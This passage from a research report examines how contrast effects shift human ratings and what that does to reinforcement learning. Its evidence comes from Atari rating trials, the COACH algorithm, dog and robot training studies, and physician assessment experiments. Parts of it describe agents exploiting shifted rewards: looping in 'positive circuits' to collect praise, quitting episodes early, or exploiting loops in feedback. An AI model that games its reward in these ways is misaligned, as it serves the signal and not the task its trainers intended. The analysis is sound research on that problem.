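In Pong the trainer did not multiply all rewards by the same number, so the proofs above do not apply. Even so, the score of −20.3 looks like a failure to learn, because losing every point is never the best strategy while lost points carry a penalty, however heavily the trainer weights wins and losses. An agent new to Pong receives almost nothing but penalties, so it has very little to learn from if the trainer makes them mild.

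### When a shift changes the best policy

The shifts in the rating trials look more like adding or subtracting points than like multiplying by a fraction. The illustrative formula from the start of the report, rating = q + k(q − m), makes the difference clear when rearranged:

rating = (1 + k)q − km

The factor (1 + k) multiplies quality by a fixed positive number, which is harmless. It widens the gap between a good and a bad performance, whereas the simulated trainer narrowed it. The term −km subtracts the same amount from every rating as long as the reference level m is constant.

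Subtracting a constant can change the best policy if the agent can influence how long an episode lasts. Imagine an agent whose every step has a quality of 0.2, and ignore discounting. It can carry on for 10 steps, for a total of 2, or stop after 2 steps, for a total of 0.4, so it should carry on. Now a person scores each step after watching a much better agent, with k = 0.5 and m = 0.8. Each step scores

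0.2 + 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −0.1

The agent earns −1 if it carries on and −0.2 if it stops early, so it learns to quit, even though every step it skips would have had some value. For k = 0.5, this happens once the reference level is more than three times the quality of the agent's steps. With weaker contrast, at k = 0.1, the reference level would have to be more than eleven times that quality.

Adding a constant c to every reward in an episode of N steps adds cN to the undiscounted return, so a negative c favours short episodes and a positive c favours long ones. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which every step earns the same reward and only the length of the episode matters. In a task that never ends, the constant adds c/(1 − γ) to the discounted return of every policy, so it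 cannot change how the policies rank.

The other safe kind of change identified by Ng and colleagues shows what it would take to repair the damage. A designer gives each state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state) to the reward for each step. The potentials of the states in between cancel out, and Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, works out what is left after N steps:

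new return = original return + γᴺΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

The agent's actions determine where and when the episode ends, so they affect the last state's potential but not the first's. In an example by Grześ, an agent can finish in a state with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, or in one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. It should choose the reward of 100, but for any γ above about 0.1 the potentials make the state with no reward look better. Setting the potential of every final state to zero removes the problem.

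Müller and Kudenko point out that a constant shift c is the same as giving every state a potential of c/(γ − 1). In the example of the agent that quits, c = −km = −0.4, so with γ = 0.9 the potential is 4. Setting the potential to zero in the final state makes the last step lose 4 points instead of 0.4. This equals the discounted total of losing 0.4 at every step forever, so the agent can no longer avoid any of the loss by stopping. A designer would need to know k and m to make this correction, but raters don't report them.

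### Generous raters cause the opposite problem

A low reference level raises scores, which can reward an agent for taking too long. Suppose reaching a goal has a quality of 1 and each step on the way has a quality of −0.1. A direct route with one step before the goal is worth 0.9, and a wandering route with nine steps before it is worth 0.1. Now suppose the scores come from a person who has been watching a very poor agent, with k = 0.5 and m = −0.5. Each step on the way scores +0.1 and the goal scores 1.75, so the direct route earns 1.85 and the wandering one earns 2.65.

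Real trainers have caused this kind of failure. In *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward*, Knox and Stone (2015) observed that people tend to give positive rewards overall. In tasks with a goal, agents that gave weight to distant rewards could get stuck in "positive circuits", loops that kept earning praise. Letting the task continue after the agent reached the goal reduced the problem and sometimes solved it, as expected from the theory of constant shifts. But generous rewards still caused trouble in tasks without an end when the learning method updated states close to the agent more often than others.

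Knox and Stone's results show that an upward shift in human scores can spoil training, but they are not evidence of contrast, because the study was about general positivity, whatever its cause. If raters also judge by contrast, one training session could produce both failures. Early clumsy play would set a low standard, and the agent would gain by wandering. As its play improved, the standard would rise until the agent gained by quitting.

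Which failure occurs also depends on how the designer turns ratings into rewards. If an algorithm uses ratings from 1 to 5 unchanged, every scored step adds to the total reward, so the agent never gains by quitting. Ten steps rated "terrible" total 10, which is more than two steps rated "good". Many designers would subtract 3, so that "average" gives a reward of zero. In the earlier example, a middling performance received 3.5 after a beginner and 2.5 after an expert. Subtracting 3 turns these ratings into rewards of +0.5 and −0.5, so what the rater saw beforehand determines whether the agent gains by prolonging the same behaviour or by cutting it short.

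### Shifts in tasks that never end

Even where a constant shift cannot change the best policy, it can make that policy harder to find. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three states, A, B and C, that an agent passes through in a loop. The agent earns 3 points for moving from A to B and nothing for the other moves, an average of 1 point per step. With γ = 0.99, the values of the three states are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. An agent needs the differences between these values to choose well, but they are at most about 2. The critic first has to learn that every state is worth roughly 100, and a small percentage error in that estimate can hide the differences.

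Adding a constant c to the rewards moves all the values by c/(1 − γ), which is 100 times c when γ = 0.99. The shift of −0.4 in the example above would therefore move every value by −40. Naik and colleagues found experimentally that adding a constant to a problem's rewards made standard methods learn much worse. They made the methods immune to the shift by keeping a running average of the rewards and subtracting it from each one.

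Subtracting the average rating could help with contrast in a continuing task, because the average would follow the rater's standard as long as that standard moved slowly. In a task with episodes of varying length, however, the subtraction shifts every rating by a constant and could introduce the quitting or wandering it was meant to remove.

### From the simulation to real raters

The simulation shows that A2C agents can fail badly when their rewards shrink as they improve. This is a concern because trainers sometimes give less feedback as an agent gets better. But the simulation has several weaknesses as a model of contrast. Ramesh and colleagues did not use their rating trials to decide how far L should fall. Those trials found a moderate shift and no evidence that a skilled agent would lose nearly all its reward.

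The simulated trainer's ratings also depend on the best game so far, whereas the human raters had seen only one earlier game. Outside Pong, the simulated trainer can underrate an agent but never overrate one, even though the beginner clip raised the human raters' scores at least as reliably as the expert clip lowered them. It even reduces the reward for a record-breaking game, which a rater judging by contrast would tend to praise.

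Shifted rewards give an agent a reason to quit or wander only when a person scores many moments within an episode, so that a longer episode collects more scores. In the rating trials, each complete game received one score. A shift of half a point would then add the same amount to a game of any length, and ignoring discounting, the agent would have no reason to shorten or prolong its games. It could still learn to prefer the worse of two games if a person judged them against different standards and gave the worse one the higher score.

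No one appears to have run an experiment that connects the two halves of the paper. Such an experiment would shift scores up and down by the amounts measured in the human trials, make the rating standard depend on the agent's recent behaviour, and repeat each training run enough times to separate the effect from chance. It would also need to compare algorithms, because one that treats each score as relative to the agent's current behaviour might learn from a moving standard that disrupts A2C.

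## Training a virtual dog: feedback that follows the learner's progress

People who score a learner less generously as it improves may be doing so on purpose, as animal trainers do. If so, an algorithm could use a falling score as information about the learner's progress. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking people to train a virtual dog, and built an algorithm based on the result.

### The experiment

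The participants, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, had to teach the dog to cross a small grid to a yellow tile as fast as possible without stepping on green tiles. The researchers told them that earlier training had made their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them an example of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles. An alright dog avoided them but took a detour that began with a step to the left. A good dog took the shortest route that avoided the green tiles.

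After every step, participants gave feedback on a slider with labels for punishments (scolding and a mild electric shock) and rewards (praise and treats). The scale ran from −50 to 50, and the slider started at "do nothing", which counted as 0.

Each person trained the dog for three episodes. The researchers had programmed all its moves in advance, so the feedback had no effect. In the first two episodes the dog was bad, alright or good, depending on the participant's group. In the third it was alright for everyone. The researchers compared the groups' feedback on the first step of that third episode:

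| First two episodes | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad (the dog then improves) | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright (the dog stays the same) | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good (the dog then gets worse) | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People who had watched a bad dog tended to reward the step, and people in the other two groups tended to punish it. The bad-dog group differed significantly from each of the other two groups (p < .01 after correcting for multiple comparisons), which did not differ significantly from each other.

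Fatigue cannot easily explain the difference, because everyone had already trained the dog for two episodes. The group with the steady dog is also a better control than the one in the Atari trials, because it gave the crucial score at the same point in the session as the other groups.

The evidence that people reward an improving dog is weaker than the evidence that the groups differ. Mean feedback for the improving dog was 9.8, well below the median of 24, so some people must have punished the step quite hard. The feedback was significantly above zero only on a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about .09. MacGlashan and colleagues do not state how many people took part, but their test statistics suggest roughly 15 to 20 in each group.

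### Why only the bad dog made a difference

Average feedback on the third episode fell by 28 points between the bad and alright groups, then rose by 7.5 between the alright and good groups. If people had simply contrasted that episode with the first two, feedback should have fallen steadily as the earlier behaviour got better. With groups of the size estimated above, the rise has a margin of error of about 15 points, so a good dog may have lowered feedback slightly compared with an alright one, but almost certainly not by another 28 points.

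The steady dog received the harshest feedback of all, so people did not judge purely by improvement either. If they had, its step would have received a score near zero, because it did what it had always done. The researchers seem to have expected such a score, since they tested for positive feedback in the bad group, negative feedback in the good group, and a difference in either direction in the alright group.

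Several explanations are possible, but the experiment tested none of them. Everyone had seen an example of a good dog before training began, and the instructions called for the fastest route. People with a steady dog already knew that the detour was wrong, so watching a good dog twice more would have added little to their standard. The Atari raters had no examples to go by, so an expert clip could show them how well the game can be played.

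People with a steady dog had also watched it make the same mistake twice and had probably scolded it. Because the dog ignored all feedback, they may have punished it harder the third time. People with a good dog were seeing the mistake for the first time and may have found it more forgivable.

The slider ratings may also have missed finer distinctions. In a later dog-training study with similar labels, 79 per cent of responses fell almost exactly on one of the five labelled points. If people mostly choose between scolding, doing nothing and praising, they can give the same scolding to a bad step and a slightly worse one.

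The results fit a rule in which trainers punish a step that falls short of the goal unless it is better than what the dog did before. The Atari trials similarly gave stronger evidence that a weak performance raises later ratings than that a strong one lowers them.

### The case for feedback that changes

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that policy-dependent feedback, which changes with the learner's current behaviour, is good teaching rather than an error. They point out that behaviour analysis, the study of how rewards and punishments change behaviour, teaches trainers to vary their feedback in three ways.

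With *diminishing returns*, the trainer praises a good action less and less as the learner adopts it. MacGlashan and colleagues note that this saves the trainer effort and removes the need for a formal end to training, because the trainer can just stop giving feedback. With *differential feedback*, the trainer gives larger rewards for larger improvements, so the learner can tell what matters most. With *policy shaping*, the trainer rewards a flawed action while it is an improvement and punishes it once the learner can do better. This can guide even a learner that is far from the best behaviour and unlikely to find it by chance.

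A single quantity produces all three patterns. Let Q(s,a) be the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then carries on as usual. Let V(s) be the return it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. V is an average of the Q values, weighted by π(s,a), the probability that the agent takes each action:

V(s) = π(s,a₁) × Q(s,a₁) + π(s,a₂) × Q(s,a₂) + …

The advantage of an action is the difference between the two:

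A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

If the agent always takes the same action in a state, V equals that action's Q value, so its advantage is zero no matter how good or bad the action is.

Suppose the dog is on its starting tile and can walk through the green, take the detour or take the shortest route. Let the Q values be 2, 6 and 10, and suppose the dog already behaves perfectly on every other tile, so that these values stay the same as it learns. Only its habits on the starting tile change:

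| Learner | Chance of green, detour, shortest | V | A(green) | A(detour) | A(shortest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 90%, 10%, 0% | 2.4 | −0.4 | +3.6 | +7.6 |
| Intermediate | 10%, 80%, 10% | 6.0 | −4.0 | 0 | +4.0 |
| Skilled | 0%, 10%, 90% | 9.6 | −7.6 | −3.6 | +0.4 |

For the beginner, V is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4, so the detour has an advantage of 6 − 2.4 = +3.6. For the skilled dog, V is 9.6, so the same detour has an advantage of −3.6. A trainer who gives feedback equal to the advantage will reward the detour at first and punish it later, a pattern called policy shaping. The reward for the shortest route shrinks from 7.6 to 0.4, a pattern called diminishing returns. At every stage, the size of the feedback matches the size of the improvement. Once the dog behaves perfectly, no action has a positive advantage, so the trainer stops giving praise.

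The dog experiment supports part of this account. Participants rewarded the detour after bad behaviour and punished it after good behaviour, as the table predicts. But they also punished the steady dog, which does not fit the account.

### How COACH uses the feedback

In ordinary actor-critic learning, the critic's error serves as an estimate of the advantage. If people already give feedback that resembles the advantage, the program can use that feedback directly and needs no critic. MacGlashan and colleagues call their algorithm Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, or COACH. After each action it adjusts the policy's parameters, θ, by

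change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)

Here f is the person's feedback and α sets the size of the adjustment. The gradient ∇π(s,a) gives the direction to change the parameters to make the action more likely. Dividing by π(s,a) compensates for the agent taking some actions, and so receiving feedback on them, more often than others. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and zero changes nothing.

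COACH does not add up future feedback and try to collect as much as possible, so it is less vulnerable to a shifted standard than the agents in the previous section. Suppose an agent chooses between actions A and B, takes A with probability p, and has one adjustable preference for each. Working through the formula, the average change in its preference for A over B is

2α × p(1 − p) × (f_A − f_B)

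Only the difference between the two scores matters. Feedback of +2 for A and +1 for B has the same average effect as −1 for A and −2 for B. If a trainer's standard rises and every score in a state drops by the same amount, COACH's adjustments are still correct on average, though individual ones become noisier.

The protection fails if the drop affects some actions more than others. It can also fail if the trainer comments on only some actions, because COACH treats silence as a score of zero. A harsh trainer who gives the better action −1 and says nothing about the worse one will teach the agent to prefer the worse action.

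MacGlashan and colleagues show that COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the feedback equals the advantage. A trainer would have to know the agent's policy to give exactly this feedback, but real trainers can only estimate the policy from the agent's behavior. Bahrpeyma points out that the guarantee concerns COACH's own objective and does not ensure that the agent learns the best policy for a separate task reward.

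The researchers compared COACH with two other algorithms in a larger grid, using simulated feedback. Q-learning is a standard method that estimates the long-term return of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. TAMER, an earlier framework by Knox and Stone, learns to predict the trainer's feedback for each action and picks the action with the highest prediction. The agent earned 5 points for reaching a goal and lost 1 for each forbidden tile. The researchers ran each combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times.

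| Type of feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task points only | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Poor, unless feedback also reached earlier steps |
| A reward for each correct step | Poor, with loops that collected praise | Good, slightly ahead of COACH | Good |
| The advantage | Poor for a long time, and 14% of runs still failed after 100 episodes | Very poor at first, and 29% of runs never improved | Best |

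Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was designed for. The two that were not designed for the advantage performed badly with it, which is the important result because people may be giving that kind of feedback. But the simulated trainer calculated the advantage exactly from the agent's policy, which no person could do. The comparison therefore shows what happens if feedback is perfectly policy-dependent, while the dog experiment suggests that people's feedback is only partly policy-dependent.

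### How a reward made a robot unlearn

TAMER treats each piece of feedback as an example of the fixed score that an action deserves in a given situation. If the scores for an action change, TAMER revises its estimate of that fixed score. This makes sense if the trainer's standard is stable, but it goes wrong if the trainer deliberately gives less praise as the learner improves.

MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They wanted it to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball, and to move forward if it saw only a cylinder. They first taught it to stay by giving many rewards in quick succession, which TAMER added together into one large signal. They then taught it to move forward for the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward for this, it moved forward.

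Suppose, for example, that the rapid rewards had taught TAMER to predict a reward of 10 for staying and 6 for moving forward, and that the single reward was worth 1. Because that reward is smaller than predicted, it lowers the estimate for staying. If TAMER moves its estimate halfway towards each new example, the estimate drops to 5.5, which is less than 6, so the robot moves forward. With COACH, any positive reward for staying makes staying more likely.

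A contrast effect could cause the same failure in TAMER. If a trainer has just watched a much better robot and gives a correct action weaker praise than usual, TAMER will lower its estimate for that action even though the trainer approved of it. COACH would strengthen the action as long as the score stayed above zero, and weaken it if contrast pushed the score below zero.

The researchers also trained the robot to perform five behaviours, such as following the ball or moving back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. COACH learned each in less than two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that the trainer built up from smaller parts, and it tended to forget earlier lessons. The trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used diminishing returns and differential feedback, so these trials show that COACH can work on a real robot with an expert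 trainer, but not how well it would work with ordinary users.

The robot example also explains less about the simulation than it might seem to. For the robot, the researchers used a simplified TAMER whose published formula adds a fraction of each score to a running total, so a positive reward can never lower an estimate. The simulated failures must therefore have had a different cause.

### Rewards as messages

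Teachers may also give less praise because they see it as a message, and expect the learner to work out from it which actions are correct rather than to collect as much praise as possible. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) compared these two possibilities in experiments.

The two kinds of teacher should behave differently when a task has several steps. Suppose a dog has to follow a path to a house and stay out of the garden, and its owner praises every correct step. A dog that takes praise to mean the step was correct will walk to the house, but one that wants as much praise as possible will go back and forth along the path and never go inside. An owner who expects the second kind of dog should avoid feedback that gives it a net reward for going back and forth.

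In one experiment, 39 people gave feedback on single steps by 24 different dogs. The feedback from 36 of the 39 participants contained at least one loop that would have benefited the dog, judging by the participant's own answers about what dogs prefer. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) reports that people continued to reward the intermediate steps even when they were training dogs that exploited the loops. Similarly, *Punishment* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues) reports that people expect a punishment that sends a message but takes nothing from the offender to work as well as one that imposes a loss.

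This view of feedback helps explain diminishing praise. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues argue that a learner that treats praise as information has no reason to change its behaviour when the praise stops, because silence does not mean that the action was wrong. If the learner instead treats praise as a reward to maximise, it has a reason to stop. The Atari agents treated feedback as this kind of reward, and damping it ruined some of them in simulation. COACH is closer to treating praise as information, because zero feedback changes nothing.

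### Why praise declines

The earlier reports of declining feedback, such as the one about Cobot, could not rule out fatigue as the cause.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues measured the decline under more controlled conditions. They asked 37 people to train one dog over eight simulated days. The dog improved according to a fixed schedule and performed perfectly on days six and seven. On a scale from −1 to 1, rewards for correct steps before the final one fell by about 0.03 a day. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, the first report of this experiment, Ho, Littman and colleagues suggest that some teachers were trying to "wean" the dog off rewards.

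If people gave feedback equal to the advantage, their rewards should have dropped to zero once the dog always took the correct step. To test whether rewards would reach zero given more time, the researchers ran a longer version with 41 people. In this version, the dog performed perfectly for seven days in a row. Rewards fell by about 0.05 a day but still averaged 0.43 on the day after those seven. At that rate, they would have taken about nine more days to reach zero.

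The advantage therefore predicts the direction of the change but greatly overestimates its speed. People seem to combine two messages, one about whether a step is correct and another about whether the learner is improving. This would also explain the results of MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment. Judged on correctness alone, the detour would earn punishment in every group because it is not the fastest route. Adding credit for improvement would turn that punishment into a reward only for the dog that had previously performed badly.

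Fatigue could explain some of the decline in these longer experiments. The slider started at "do nothing" each time, so a bored participant could save effort by moving it less. The comparison between groups in MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that people respond to the learner's progress.

Policy-dependent feedback also requires people to know how good the learner currently is. Participants in the eight-day experiment rated the dog's ability at the end of each day, and their ratings closely followed its true ability, with an average correlation of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match). They were worse at judging how much it had improved since the day before. The 2019 paper gives an average correlation of 0.44 for improvement, although the first report of the same experiment gave 0.85. The correlation in the longer experiment was 0.49, which makes the lower figure more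 credible. This weakness matters less for COACH because the advantage depends on the learner's current ability, not on how fast it is changing.

### Why teaching does not explain the Atari ratings

Ramesh and colleagues propose that contrast effects alone explain the drifting and increasingly sparse feedback that earlier researchers had interpreted as advice, communication or a response to the learner's policy. The dog experiments show that this claim is too broad. A trainer who praises an action less because the learner has mastered it may not be misjudging it, and the steady dog received harsh feedback even though there was no change in its performance to create a contrast.

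But the teaching explanation does not fit the Atari trials either. The dog trainers had a goal to teach the learner in front of them, and they believed their feedback would help. The Atari raters watched separate recordings and had no agent to train, yet their scores still shifted, though some may have imagined they were encouraging a learner.

The standard of comparison also differed, because people in the dog experiment compared the dog with its own earlier behaviour, which is roughly what the advantage requires, while people in the Atari trials compared one agent with another. An expert clip does not show how the moderate agent usually plays, so a score that depends on the clip does not measure the moderate agent's progress.

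COACH could still work if a rater applied the same borrowed standard to every action, because all the scores would shift together. Problems arise when the standard changes between scores. For the intermediate dog in the earlier example, correct policy-dependent feedback is 0 for the detour and +4 for the shortest route.

Now suppose the rater's standard is the V of the dog they have just watched, and they score the detour after watching the beginner and the shortest route after watching the skilled dog. The detour gets 6 − 2.4 = +3.6 and the shortest route gets 10 − 9.6 = +0.4. COACH would then strengthen the detour more than the better route, because it cannot detect that the scores used different standards.

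Researchers could separate teaching from contrast by showing all raters the same recordings and telling only half the raters that the agent learns from their scores. If scores shifted only in that half, that would suggest teaching. Neither Ramesh and colleagues nor MacGlashan and colleagues included this comparison.

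## Physicians rating trainee doctors: the closest human precedent

The Atari raters had no practice judging game-playing programs, so their scores may have shifted because they had no settled idea of what score an average game deserved. Senior doctors who assess trainees should know what average performance looks like in their own field. In an experiment published in 2012, Peter Yeates, Kevin Eva and two colleagues tested whether this knowledge keeps the doctors' scores steady.

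### Three good trainees or three poor ones

The raters were 41 attending physicians (senior doctors who supervise others) from England and Wales. All had used the Mini Clinical Evaluation Exercise (Mini-CEX), in which a senior doctor watches a trainee with a patient and scores the performance. For the experiment, they watched videos of first-year doctors interviewing patients. According to the University of British Columbia, where Eva was a professor, the doctors in the videos followed scripts for good, borderline or poor performances.

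Twenty of the physicians, chosen at random, watched and scored three good performances, and the other 21 watched and scored three poor ones. Everyone then scored the same three borderline performances from 1 (well below expectations) to 6 (well above), with 3 meaning borderline. The borderline performances scored an average of 2.7 after good performances and 3.4 after poor ones, a difference of 0.67 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.28 to 1.07).

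The scores also implied a verdict on each trainee. The middle row of this table is what remains after subtracting the reported fails and passes:

| Verdict on the borderline videos | After good performances | After poor performances |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | 33 of 60 (55%) | 15 of 63 (24%) |
| Borderline | 22 of 60 (37%) | 23 of 63 (37%) |
| Pass | 5 of 60 (8%) | 25 of 63 (40%) |

The two groups gave the intended verdict equally often, but when they didn't, the first group nearly always failed the trainee and the second usually passed them. In *Determining influence, interaction and causality of Contrast and Sequence effects in OSCEs*, Yeates, Moult and colleagues attributed 24 per cent of the variation in scores to the earlier videos and 18 per cent to the physicians' general severity or leniency. The earlier trainees therefore affected scores at least as much as the assessor's strictness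 did.

This design avoids the Atari trials' problem with the control group, because both groups of physicians scored the borderline videos at the same point in the sequence, fourth to sixth. But no group saw middling performances first, so the experiment cannot show which of the two contexts changed the scores.

We can use the verdicts to roughly compare the size of the contrast effect in physicians and Atari raters. If we pair every assessment made after poor performances with every one made after good performances, the verdict after poor performances was better in about 71 per cent of pairs, counting ties as half. The equivalent figure for the Atari raters, comparing those who had seen a beginner with those who had seen an expert, was about 78 to 81 per cent. The physicians' lower figure does not show that they were harder to sway, because sorting scores into three verdicts hides some of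 the shift.

### One earlier performance is enough

The physicians had watched three context videos, while the Atari raters watched only one. In *Relatively speaking*, Yeates, Cardell and colleagues (2015) tested whether a single video was enough to produce a contrast effect. They randomised 61 clinicians to three groups, and each group watched a good, a borderline and a poor performance in a different order. Each video showed a different trainee with the same patient.

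| Video | Average when seen first | Average when seen second |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 4.36 | 5.01, after the poor video |
| Borderline | 3.55 | 2.96, after the good video |
| Poor | no significant difference | no significant difference (after the borderline video) |

One earlier performance raised or lowered the next score by about 0.6 points. The baseline here does come from the first position, but as in the Atari trials, a position effect alone could not both raise and lower scores.

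Deliberate teaching also cannot explain the effect, because the clinicians were rating different trainees rather than watching one learner improve. They had no reason to praise a good trainee more because a different trainee had just done badly.

*Relatively speaking* concludes from the whole series of ratings that the strength of the contrast depends on an average of recent experiences. The reference level m in the illustrative formula would then be a running average. If human standards work this way, a run of poor games should lower them again and undo some of the damage. This could not happen with the simulated trainer in the Atari paper.

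### How a scale stretches

The psychologist Allen Parducci developed range-frequency theory in the 1960s to explain why the same thing gets different ratings in different company. In this theory people have no fixed scale in their heads and build one from the examples that come to mind. They tend to spread the scale evenly between the worst example and the best, which Parducci called the range principle. They also tend to use each part of the scale equally often, so a rating depends on how many of the examples are worse. This is the frequency principle. The judgement is a compromise:

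judgement = w × (range value) + (1 − w) × (frequency value)

Experiments usually put the weight w at about 0.5.

Suppose quality runs from 0 to 100, and a physician remembers two earlier trainees, one at 20 and one at 80. A new trainee at 50 is halfway between them and better than one of the two, so both values are 0.5. On a scale from 1 to 6, that becomes 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5.

Now the physician watches three good trainees first, at 85, 90 and 100. The scale now stretches from 20 to 100, so the trainee at 50 is only (50 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 0.375 of the way up. Only one of the other five trainees is worse, so the frequency value is 0.2. The third row of the table shows the same trainee after three poor ones.

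| Other trainees in mind | Range value | Frequency value | Judgement | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 80 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 20, 80, 85, 90, 100 | 0.375 | 0.2 | 0.29 | 2.4 |
| 0, 10, 15, 20, 80 | 0.625 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 4.6 |

The theory also predicts that experience should narrow the gap between the two ratings. If the physician remembered twenty trainees spread evenly between 20 and 80, three new ones would have much less effect, and the two ratings would be 3.0 and 4.0. If those twenty included the very worst and the very best, new trainees could not widen the range, and the gap would shrink to about a third of a point. The real physicians must have met hundreds of trainees, yet their scores differed by twice that. Either they recalled few of those trainees, or they gave more weight to the ones they had just seen.

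### What happened to the comments

If context only stretches the scale, raters should notice the same things in a performance but value them differently. The 2015 experiment could test this because the clinicians also wrote up to 200 words of feedback on each video. Yeates and colleagues found that the comments became more positive or negative along with the scores, but their content did not change. They argued that the effect must therefore involve more than difficulty turning an impression into a number.

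That argument is limited, because words such as "good" and "reasonable" also form a scale, which can stretch as a numerical one can. Range-frequency theory would predict a change in tone without a change in content.

But the first analysis had measured content crudely, comparing how much of the feedback concerned communication with how much concerned factual knowledge. In *Comparatively salient*, Gingerich, Schokking and Yeates looked more closely at the same comments. They printed each one on a slip of paper and asked 45 people, most of them health professionals or students, to sort the slips into piles with similar content. The sorters did not know which video the clinician who wrote each comment had seen before. A statistical method then grouped the comments that people had often put together.

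| Kind of comment | Video seen first | Video seen second |
|---|---|---|
| **Good video** (second: after the poor one) | | |
| Full praise, including communication | 2 | 11 |
| Brief praise for the interview | 4 | 3 |
| Praise, but some questions omitted | 8 | 4 |
| Praise, but possible diagnoses missed | 5 | 1 |
| **Borderline video** (second: after the good one) | | |
| Asked relevant, detailed questions | 10 | 1 |
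| Friendly, but should begin with open questions | 7 | 7 |
| Disorganised, too many closed questions | 5 | 11 |

The distribution of comments changed significantly for both videos. It did not change significantly for the poor video, whose scores had not shifted either.

The changes follow the differences between successive trainees. The poor trainee communicated badly, and clinicians who had just watched her wrote more about how well the good trainee communicated. The good trainee took a detailed history (the patient's account of the illness), and after watching this, only one clinician in 19 credited the borderline trainee with doing the same. Gingerich and colleagues suggest that a feature attracts attention when it differs from what came just before. If so, context affects what people notice as well as how they score it.

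The sorting method weakens this evidence, because the sorters also grouped comments by tone. Comments in two of the groups for the borderline video describe the same fault, too few open questions, and differ mainly in how harsh they are. Some of the movement between groups may therefore reflect the change in tone that the first analysis already found. The change in comments on the good video is harder to explain by tone. The trainee left out the same questions whichever video came first, but comments suggesting an improvement fell from 13 of 19 to 5 of 19.

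Even so, a clinician can notice an omission and decide not to mention it. The clinicians were asked for feedback to give the trainee, and Gingerich and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback is an imperfect record of what the clinicians observed. A better test would be to ask raters to list everything they saw.

### A question with its own units

Another way to separate perception from scale use is to ask raters for a quantity with a fixed meaning. In *'You're certainly relatively competent'*, Yeates, O'Neill and colleagues (2013) showed consultants the same videos in either descending or ascending order of quality. The consultants scored each trainee and estimated what percentage of other first-year doctors would do better on the same task.

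The consultants who started with the best trainees gave lower scores overall than those who started with the worst, 2.97 against 3.50. They also estimated that more of the other trainees would do better, 57.4 per cent against 43.4 per cent. People can differ in what they mean by a "3", but a percentage of first-year doctors is less open to interpretation, so the consultants' opinions seem to have shifted along with their scores.

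The consultants may have changed their opinion of other trainees. After watching several good first-year doctors, a consultant could reasonably think more highly of first-year doctors in general and still see the current one accurately. The researchers had hoped that thinking about typical performance might weaken the contrast effect, but the consultants' idea of typical performance shifted too.

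Together, the three experiments make it unlikely that contrast only changes which number a rater picks. They do not show how much of the effect comes from a changed standard and how much from changed attention, which matters for training agents. If a rater's standard has moved by a known amount, a designer can in principle correct the score. But if an expert's fast returns have drawn the rater's attention to a middling player's slow ones, the rater may have overlooked something the player did well, and adjusting the score cannot recover that information.

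### Poor performances hardly move

The 2013 and 2015 studies both found significant contrast effects in ratings of good and borderline performances, but not of poor ones. Bravo and Kravitz had also found no contrast in ratings of a poor instructor.

Lack of room at the bottom of the scale is not a full explanation, because the poor video averaged about 2.3 in the comment study, more than a point above the minimum. Perhaps some faults are obvious by any standard. Clinicians wrote that the poor trainee tapped her pen, looked uninterested and dismissed the patient's worry about driving. If bad play in a game is equally obvious, raters may be fairly consistent about an agent's worst behaviour and most easily swayed once the agent becomes competent.

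### Does expertise protect raters?

All these clinicians were experienced, and those in the 2015 study had been trained in assessment, so expertise doesn't make people immune to contrast effects. It is harder to say whether expertise helps. The 2012 experiment found no association between physicians' years of practice and the scores they gave, but this shows only that longer-serving physicians were not harsher or kinder overall. The earlier videos could still have affected them more, or less, than other physicians.

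In the 2013 study, consultants' confidence in their ratings was unrelated to the size of the contrast effect, which suggests that they were unaware of it. Asking raters to flag the scores they feel unsure about would therefore not catch the effect.

Evidence from real assessments is mixed. Yeates, Moreau and Eva (2015), in *Are Examiners' Judgments in OSCE-Style Assessments Influenced by Contrast Effects?*, analysed a British clinical examination and a set of Canadian medical school interviews. Candidates scored lower when those before them had scored higher, and the link was stronger for the average score of the previous three candidates than for the score of the immediately preceding candidate. The effect explained at most 11 per cent of the variation in scores, less than in the laboratory. However, it persisted after examiners had judged several people.

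A later study of a medical school examination in England found no evidence of a contrast effect. Students moved between stations, each with its own task and examiner, and some examiners also scored videos placed between the live students. The same video could follow strong students for one examiner and weak students for another. Yeates and colleagues report that the videos averaged 19.5 after stronger students and 18.9 after weaker ones, on a scale from 6 to 27. The difference was not significant (p = .40) and was in the opposite direction to a contrast effect. Based on the test statistic, the result is still compatible with a small contrast effect of up to about 0.8 points.

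These examiners had more help than those in the experiments. They knew the correct diagnosis, marked against prompts written for each task, and had practised by scoring videos and discussing the results. The students were also more alike. The preceding students differed from the one in the video by only 11 to 13 per cent on average, whereas the experiments used scripts to make the differences obvious. The study cannot show whether the help or the similarity prevented a contrast effect.

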